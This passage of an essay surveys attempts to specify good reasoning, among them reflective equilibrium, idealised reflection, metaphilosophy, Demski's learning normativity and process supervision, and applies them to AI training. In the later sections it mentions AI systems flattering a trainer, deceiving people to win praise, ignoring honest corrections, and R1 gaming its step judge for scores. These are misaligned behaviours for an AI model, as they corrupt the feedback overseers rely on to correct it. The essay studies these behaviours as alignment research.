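Strict acceptance rules can also reject changes that would lead to later improvements. The best agent in the SWE-bench experiment had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents. A rule that required every change to raise the score would have rejected both, and the search might never have found the best agent. Zhang and colleagues' system kept the weaker versions in the archive, where it could build on them without using them to do work for users. So developers can be fairly permissive about which variants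 to explore inside a secure test environment and much stricter about which ones to use. This separation would be harder to maintain for a system that revises itself while it works.

The woman can't archive copies of herself, but she can write down her current view and her reasons for it, and ask a friend to compare them with what she says at the end of the year. The friend might notice that she no longer answers an objection she used to take seriously.

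## Attempts to specify good reasoning

The friend could do more than compare two sets of notes if somebody had written down what good reasoning is. Many people have tried. For each attempt, it helps to ask what it needs as input, what it returns, and at what point someone has to rely on the standard they hoped to get from it.

### Criteria that ignore the subject

Coherence is a pass-or-fail test of a complete set of credences. Applying it doesn't require an opinion about population ethics, so people who disagree about everything else can accept it. But someone who expects the sun to rise and someone who expects it not to can both pass. The criterion for logical inductors is stricter, but reasoners who disagree can still both meet it, and neither test helps anyone choose between them.

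Philosophers have also looked for criteria that apply to single steps of reasoning. *Norms of Reasoning* (McHugh, 2024) gives the example of Ken, who believes that policies that hurt motorists are bad and concludes that a new carbon tax is bad. If he never considered whether the tax would hurt motorists, his conclusion doesn't follow. If he assumed without evidence that it would, his conclusion follows, but his starting point is bad. McHugh separates the norms for starting points from the norms for transitions from premises to conclusions, because someone can make faultless transitions from stupid beliefs.

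Philosophers have given several accounts of what makes a transition in reasoning good. John Broome's is roughly that a good transition brings the reasoner's attitudes into line with what coherence requires. For example, someone who believes that it is raining, and that the match is off if it is raining, ought to believe that the match is off. McHugh objects that some good transitions don't correspond to any requirement. A person may correctly infer from "it is raining" that it is either raining or Tuesday, but she isn't irrational if she doesn't. She may also reasonably decline to believe what a stranger tells her, although believing what people say is usually a good way to reason.

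On another account, a step in reasoning is good if its premises are reasons for its conclusion. But people can reason well from false premises, which aren't normally reasons for anything.

McHugh and Jonathan Way prefer to say that a good transition preserves what they call fittingness. A belief is fitting if it is true, so a good transition from true beliefs leads to another true belief, other things being equal. The qualification allows for exceptions, such as believing what a liar says, and McHugh and Way explain it in terms of what is normally the case.

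To use this account, someone has to know which conclusions are normally true. That is manageable for testimony, because people often find out later whether a witness was right. But suppose the woman with the population question wonders whether moving from "nearly everyone recoils from this moral conclusion" to "it is false" is a good transition. She would need to know how often such conclusions are false, and if she knew that, she would already know a great deal of ethics.

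### Reflective equilibrium

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman proposed a way to manage without such outside knowledge. He thought that people justify rules of inference and particular inferences by bringing them into agreement with each other. If a rule conflicts with an inference they accept, they give up whichever they are less willing to keep. John Rawls later applied the method to ethics and called its end point reflective equilibrium. Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) describes philosophers doing much the same with concepts such as knowledge. They give considerable but not unlimited weight to their intuitions about cases, and they also care about how simple and appealing a rule is.

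Suppose the woman starts with the rule that the better population is the one with more total happiness. A trillion people with one unit each have 1,000 billion units, and ten billion people with 80 units each have 800 billion, so by this rule the huge population is better. If she is sure that the small one is better, she has to drop the rule. She might try average happiness instead. But if a million people are in agony, at −100 units each, adding another million at −90 raises the average from −100 to −95, so her new rule implies that adding them makes things better. She finds this monstrous and starts again. She may eventually find a rule she can accept, or she may decide that her judgement about the huge population was wrong.

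The method takes a reasoner's present rules and judgements, along with how firmly she holds each one, and produces a revised set of rules and judgements that agree. She doesn't need a standard from outside, but how firmly she holds each one serves as a standard, because it determines which she gives up when two conflict.

Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett objected to the method in 1980 because a person's rules and judgements can agree and still be wrong. Many people commit the gambler's fallacy, such as thinking that black is more likely than usual after a run of reds at roulette. Suppose a man accepts this as a rule and also finds each instance of it convincing. He is in equilibrium, but after five reds he is 80 percent sure of black and will pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on black and is worth about 50 cents. Stich and Nisbett noted that a nineteenth-century logic textbook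 had taught this rule, so people can think about it explicitly and still accept it.

Defenders of the method reply that the man hasn't considered enough. Norman Daniels and others distinguish narrow equilibrium, between rules and cases, from wide equilibrium, which also includes background theories. The man presumably believes that earlier spins of a roulette wheel don't affect later ones. If so, five reds followed by a black is as likely as six reds in a row (one in 64 each, ignoring the zero), so black has an even chance after five reds. He now has to give something up, and most people would give up the rule.

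He could give up the belief about the ball instead. But then the casino's records would be evidence against him, since black would follow about 500 out of 1,000 runs of five reds, and he expected 800. A determined gambler can explain that away too, but only by accepting a growing number of strange claims about roulette wheels. So wide equilibrium makes the fallacy harder to keep but doesn't rule it out. In population ethics, the woman has plenty of background theories but no comparable records to check them against.

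L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that the gambler's fallacy is a slip, like a tired speaker's grammatical error, and that the gambler's underlying ability to reason is sound. This may be true of most gamblers, but one needs some idea of which inferences are right to count the fallacy as a slip and not as part of the ability. Stich and Nisbett suggested appealing to the reflective equilibrium of experts, but then one has to choose the experts, and a person who reasons badly would presumably choose experts who make the same mistakes.

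One could also accept that the gambler is justified but say that he is wrong. This seems the most honest reply, but it abandons the idea that reaching equilibrium makes reasoning good. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), the philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, raises the same worry about future AI systems. Their beliefs may become consistent through careful reflection and still be wrong if they began with the wrong intuitions.

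### Reflection under better conditions

The woman's own equilibrium might be poor because she is tired, badly informed or too fond of her first ideas. So one might define the right conclusion as the one she would reach if none of these were true of her. In 2021, Carlsmith examined a version of this view about values, called "idealizing subjectivism". It holds that something is valuable relative to a person if, *and because*, she would value it after some process of idealisation, such as learning all the relevant facts or becoming more consistent. The "because" rules out the case where she would merely come to recognise a value that was there anyway, since her idealised judgement would then be good evidence of the standard but not its source.

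The view explains how people can be wrong about what they value. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot with no feelings. If he knew, he would stop caring. In another, a woman tries to raise average happiness, but would switch to total happiness if somebody showed her what the average view implies.

Idealizing subjectivism takes a person and a description of better conditions as input, and its output is whatever she would think under those conditions. When there is an independent truth, people can choose the conditions by whether they lead to it. For example, the ideal judge of the time of day is whoever gets the time right. But idealizing subjectivists don't think there is an independent truth about value, so they can't choose the conditions that way.

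Full information may be a less neutral choice than it sounds. Carlsmith points out that no human brain could hold it, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with tiny mirrors and complicated patterns of light, for reasons that ordinary Joe can't follow. Galaxy Joe says the result is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Ordinary Joe would rather have happy puppies. By hypothesis, he would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the process of becoming him, but he has to decide whether that would educate him or turn him into an alien.

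Smaller examples raise the same doubt. Suppose an altruist hears of a novel that contains no false statements or bad logic but turns nearly everyone who reads it into an egoist. If ideal conditions include having read every book, her idealised self is an egoist. If they exclude books that corrupt people, someone has to say which books those are. Carlsmith considers testing whether a message would have been equally persuasive with any other content, as a hypnotist's might be. But people also become attached to whatever town they grew up in, and most don't regard that as brainwashing. The test also misses the novel, because the novel works through its content.

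The order of reflection can matter as much as the conditions. Suppose one book would persuade the woman that intuitions about very large numbers are worthless, and another would persuade her that any theory that clashes with a strong intuition is mistaken. If she reads the attack on intuitions first, the second book will seem naive to her, and she may end up favouring the huge population. If she reads the defence first, she will dismiss the attack because it clashes with some strong intuitions. The versions of her that result from the two orders could vote, but somebody would have to decide how many votes each gets.

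She could try to choose the conditions by her own attitudes, but she has begun to doubt her present attitudes, and they may not settle strange cases like the galaxy-sized brain. To use the attitudes she would have under ideal conditions, she would first have to specify those conditions. Carlsmith concludes that people can choose to treat various hypothetical selves as authorities, to different degrees, but that they have to make this choice themselves. This seems right about values, and it is a reason not to expect idealised reflection to supply a standard that a person didn't already have.

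### What philosophers are doing

Perhaps a better approach is to study how people already reason about questions like hers. The computer engineer Wei Dai calls this subject metaphilosophy. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, his 2019 essay, describes philosophy as what people do with questions for which they have no established method. Mathematicians can settle an argument with a proof, but no fixed number of replies and counter-replies seems to settle one in philosophy.

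Dai compares philosophy to a machine Schmidhuber imagined, which can revise its printed answer any number of times. The machine counts as solving a problem if it eventually stops revising and its last answer is correct. Someone watching it can never tell whether the current answer is the last. A logical inductor has the same drawback, since its guarantees hold eventually, but not by any known time.

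Dai also offers a simple model of how philosophers work. They propose ideas and arguments, evaluate existing ones, and change over time in ways that affect how they do both. One might train an AI system on many examples of philosophers' verdicts so that it imitates how they evaluate arguments, then let it search for the arguments it rates highest. Dai thinks this could work but sees no reason to be confident. The approach leaves out how philosophers propose ideas, for which there are few examples to learn from, and how they gradually change, which nobody can observe.

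Suppose a system had learned to evaluate arguments by studying everything philosophers wrote before 1960. It might predict very well what those philosophers would say about each other's arguments. But the modern debate about population ethics largely began later, so the system would have no examples of people discovering that cases in population ethics were hard.

One reader suggested building many models of philosophical reasoning, improving them, and checking whether they come to agree with each other and with careful human reasoning. Dai answered that the models might all fail on some class of problems that nobody has noticed. He would prefer to understand philosophy at least as well as people now understand mathematics or science. Failing that, he imagines putting good researchers and philosophers somewhere safe and giving them as long as they want. This plan has no written standard of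 good reasoning, but its organisers would still have to decide whom to invite and how the participants should treat one another.

Some people doubt that metaphilosophy is well defined. One reader of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, a later post by Dai, complained in a reply that anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem ends up doing metaphilosophy. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* is narrower, treating philosophical reasoning as the ability to divide a subject into parts that people can study separately, as when physicists do physics without knowing any psychology. This is a more definite target for an algorithm, but only *valid* divisions count, and the woman doesn't know whether "total happiness" and "average happiness" are valid parts of her question.

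Dai's question was still open in June 2026. In an interview that month for the research organisation Forethought, he discussed whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before trusting AI systems with crucial questions about the long-run future.

Carlsmith argues in his 2026 essay that people don't need to specify good reasoning now. They need to take the next few steps well, as they always have, without knowing where those steps will eventually lead. He expects advanced AI systems to be able to reason as people would on reflection, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to. He calls this reasoning "human-like" instead of "correct" because there may be no single correct way to extend a moral concept to new cases. If so, teaching it might be more like raising someone in a culture than like teaching science.

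In some cases, an AI system could simply ask people what they think. Carlsmith gives manipulation as an example of a case where it couldn't. Suppose a system is unsure whether a way of talking to people would be manipulative, and it foresees that they will approve if it describes the situation one way and object if it describes it another. Before asking them, it has to decide which description is fair, which is part of what it wanted to ask.

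Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic. He gives about 60 percent odds that the world could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. His argument relies partly on people's ability to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Human philosophers could therefore grade AI systems until the systems were somewhat better than the graders, and each improved generation could then grade the next. The graders would assess how well a system reasons, not whether they like its answer.

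Repeated self-evaluation requires only that each generation can recognize a slightly better successor, but the risk of error accumulates. Suppose each generation has a 90 percent chance of choosing a successor that is better, and otherwise picks one that only argues more impressively. The chance that ten generations all choose well is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. In another interview for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse told the same author that he doubted this process would work as well as it needs to.

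Bentham's Bulldog thinks a plan from Carl Shulman may be more promising. Developers would give different AI systems different "epistemic constitutions", meaning broad instructions for how to reason. One system might be told to give a lot of weight to intuitions about cases, and another to simple theories. The developers would see which constitution did best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts and mathematics, and then use it for questions whose answers can't be checked.

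This uses other subjects to supply the track record that the woman lacks. The standard of good reasoning enters through the assumption that habits that work in those subjects will also work in ethics. Suppose the winning constitution gives simplicity a lot of weight because simple theories have done so well in physics. It might then rank the rule about total happiness above a messier theory that fits people's judgements better. Philosophers disagree about whether simplicity deserves so much weight in ethics, and success at forecasting the weather can't settle that. The plan would still be useful for excluding constitutions that produce bad reasoning about everything.

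### Corrections that are themselves open to correction

Demski's *Learning Normativity* (2020) starts from the fact that children learn to speak correctly even though the adults they learn from make mistakes and no linguist has ever written down all the rules. Demski lists many sources of information about correct usage, including what people say, what they approve of, and the rules in grammar books. A child can learn from all of these, though each is sometimes wrong. He wants a theory of how a machine could learn good behaviour, including good reasoning, from such sources.

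This requires more than treating each correction as slightly uncertain, because a later correction may change how the earlier ones should be read. Suppose a teacher is training an AI system to write about population ethics. The system has written five essays in favour of the huge population, each with a gap in the argument, and the teacher has marked all five "wrong". The system is 80 percent sure that the marks are about the conclusions and 20 percent sure that they are about the arguments. If they are about the conclusions, the teacher almost certainly thinks the small population is better. If they are about the arguments, they give no evidence of which population the teacher favours, so the chance is 50 percent. Altogether, the system is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90 percent sure that the teacher favours the small population.

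The system then writes a sixth essay, in favour of the *small* population, again with a gap in the argument. The teacher marks this one "wrong" too. A teacher marking conclusions would do this only by accident, say one time in 20, while a teacher marking arguments would do it nine times in ten. The two possibilities now have weights of 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the chance that the teacher is marking arguments rises from 20 to about 82 percent. The system's confidence that the teacher favours the small population falls to about 59 percent, because the marks on the first five essays now probably reflect their arguments rather than their conclusions.

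An ordinary Bayesian reasoner can do this much because the example gave it both interpretations in advance. Demski agrees that such a reasoner can learn without perfect feedback if it starts with the right credences. However, nobody knows which credences are right. The teacher might want to explain that she marks more harshly in the evening, or that the system takes her remarks too literally. Those explanations are feedback about how to interpret feedback, and she may get them wrong too.

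Designers usually train a machine with a loss function, a formula that scores its mistakes. If they can't write down the right formula, they might have the machine learn it. They then need a second formula to score how well it has learned the first, and so on. Demski proposes that every level's formula should be open to correction by the other levels.

He also wants people to be able to object to a system's way of thinking as well as its results. For example, a system might learn that pleasing its teacher always earns good marks, and so flatter her. Even if its essays were excellent, she would need to be able to tell it that pleasing her was the wrong reason for writing them.

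In the usual Bayesian setting, a trainer could strike out a hypothesis she disliked, but this correction doesn't generalise to similar hypotheses. Suppose the system gives 30 percent each to two bad hypotheses of the same kind and 40 percent to a good one. If the trainer strikes out one of the bad ones, the remaining probabilities are scaled up to total 100 percent. The other bad one then rises to 43 percent, whereas anyone who understood her objection would have lowered it.

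*Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski's 2021 follow-up, explains why an overseer doesn't solve this. A second level added to the system could learn which hypotheses people dislike and discourage similar ones, but it may also reason badly, and nothing oversees it. A reader suggested a component that reads a log of the system's thoughts and uses it to modify the system, sometimes including the component itself. Demski didn't rule this out, but said it was unclear how the updating should work, because how much the system endorses a hypothesis could depend on how much it already endorses it.

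One objection is that the levels never end. People can give feedback about answers, about how to interpret that feedback, and perhaps about how to learn to interpret it, but they soon run out of things to say. If the system stays completely uncertain at the higher levels, it can't learn anything at the lower ones either, because it has no way to interpret corrections. Demski proposes sharing lessons between levels. "Prefer the simpler explanation" is reasonable advice about essays, about what a teacher's marks mean, and about how to work out what marks mean. So is "don't put much weight on something a person said in a hurry". A system that learns such a lesson at one level could apply it at all the others, including those that nobody gives feedback on.

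In 2021, a reviewer signing as Jérémy, working with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, doubted that this ends the regress. If a lesson applies everywhere, he asked, what provides feedback on how the system applies it? Sharing lessons also assumes that higher levels don't keep producing new and more important ones. And if a single level accepts feedback about itself, the result will depend heavily on where it started, so two such systems may not reach the same view. The last point seems the most serious, because it is the gambler's equilibrium with more levels.

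Jérémy also objected to the example of language. Journalists and novelists follow different norms, so a learner has no single ideal of correct usage to approach. That may make language a better example for ethics than Demski intended, if Carlsmith is right that there may be no single correct way to extend moral concepts.

Demski tried to show that his requirements could be met by building on a "quantilizer". This is a program that takes a set of mostly safe options, ranks them by an imperfect measure of value, and picks at random from, say, the top-ranked tenth. If one option in 1,000 is disastrous, the program has at most a one in 100 chance of picking a disastrous one, however bad the ranking is. In Demski's version, the program also picks the measures and the sets of options for further rounds, until more rounds make no difference. He found two faults in this version. The designers would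 fix in advance how each piece of feedback changes the system, so the system couldn't reinterpret the feedback. And a bad starting point could introduce subtle errors into later rounds and then disappear, leaving nothing for a trainer to object to.

In 2024 he described a simpler requirement, which he calls complete feedback. In terms of logical induction, the trainer should be able to add any trader she likes to the market. If she dislikes how a trader behaves, she can add one that places the opposite orders and cancels it out. By contrast, a system that receives only rewards can never rule out the hypothesis that whatever gets rewarded is good, because that hypothesis predicts every pattern of rewards.

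A system like this accepts all the feedback it has already received, but it need not defer to feedback it expects. If it predicts that people will praise a plan only because it has deceived them, that praise is no reason to adopt the plan. Demski calls feedback "legitimate" when it is not the result of such manipulation. The woman drew the same distinction between a year of study and a pill. The system has to learn this distinction from examples because nobody can define it.

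He considers complete feedback necessary but not sufficient for safety. The trainer still has to notice bad reasoning, and when a reader asked for the mathematics, he conceded that it was unfinished. He also leaves open how to stop a system from ignoring honest corrections that it wrongly considers illegitimate without giving it a motive to manipulate people.

### Marking the steps

Developers of language models already use a modest form of feedback on reasoning, which researchers call process supervision. They mark the individual steps of a model's reasoning rather than only its final answer.

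In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared marking only a model's final answers with marking each step of its reasoning on school mathematics problems. The two methods led to about the same number of correct answers, and marking only the answers took much less work. But models marked only on their answers more often reached a correct answer through faulty steps. With step-by-step feedback, or feedback from a model trained to imitate it, 3.4 percent of correct answers contained faulty reasoning, compared with 14 percent for the best earlier method.

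Hunter Lightman and colleagues, in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), used harder problems and had people label about 800,000 solution steps as good, bad or neutral. A model trained on these labels then chose the best of 1,860 attempted solutions to each problem. Its choice was correct 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for a model trained only on final answers and 69.6 percent for picking the most common answer.

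The method needs people who can recognize a bad step, as mathematicians usually can, but it doesn't need a general description of good mathematics. But small error rates add up in a long argument. If a judge wrongly rejects 2 percent of good steps, a perfect 20-step solution has only about a 67 percent chance (0.98²⁰) of getting through without an objection.

People are slow and expensive judges of reasoning, so researchers have tried to automate the judging. In *Math-Shepherd* (2023), a program rates a step by having a model continue from it many times and counting how often it reaches the correct answer, so the method works only when that answer is already known. Chujie Zheng and colleagues found in *ProcessBench* (2024) that models trained to judge steps often did badly on problems harder than those they had learned from. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had tried process supervision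 for R1 and given it up, because it was hard to define a single step, hard to tell whether a step was correct, and the model learned to get high scores from the judge without reasoning better. DeepSeek instead trained R1 mainly on whether its final answers were right.

In population ethics, people could mark steps without knowing the answer, which is an advantage over marking answers. A good judge would notice if a chain of thought slid from "barely happy" to "unhappy" halfway through. But judges would disagree about steps like "this conclusion is repugnant, so the premise is false", and they would need to settle how much intuitions count before they could mark them. In McHugh's terms, marking steps mostly tests transitions, so a model could get full marks for reasoning carefully from a one-sided choice of considerations. Written reasoning also often differs from the process that produced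 the answer, so full marks for the text wouldn't show that the model had reasoned well.

### What has to be right from the start

The proposals differ in how much somebody has to get right before they are of any use.

| Proposal | What has to be right from the start | What people can correct later |
|---|---|---|
| Idealised reflection | The better conditions and the order of reflection | Only their guesses about where the reflection would lead |
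| An algorithm for philosophy | The algorithm | Little, unless it includes a good way of revising itself |
| Reflective equilibrium | Enough sound judgements to expose the bad ones | Any single rule or judgement |
| Complete feedback | The trainer's eye for bad reasoning, and examples of legitimate feedback | Any part of the system, in principle |
| Process supervision | The judge's eye for a bad step | The model's reasoning, but not the judge's |

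Idealised reflection and an explicit algorithm need a full specification. If the woman defines the right answer as what she would believe after reading every book, and leaves out the warning about corrupting novels, then by her own definition there is no mistake to find. The other three can begin with a poor description, or none, provided that somebody reliably notices errors. (Coherence tests can help with the noticing, but as they never identify which belief is at fault, they can't do all of it.)

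"Reliably" is a stronger condition than it may seem. Suppose the woman has 200 yes-or-no opinions, 60 of them wrong, and reverses every one that looks like a mistake. If she spots half of the wrong ones but also reverses a quarter of the right ones, she corrects 30 and spoils 35. Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as badly when it revised its multiple-choice answers. If she reverses only a tenth of the right ones, she corrects 30 and spoils 14, so the review is worth doing even though she has no better idea than before of what good reasoning is.

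She could measure both rates on logic puzzles or forecasts, but not on her moral opinions, so she would have to assume, like Shulman, that skill at spotting mistakes in one subject helps somewhat in the other.
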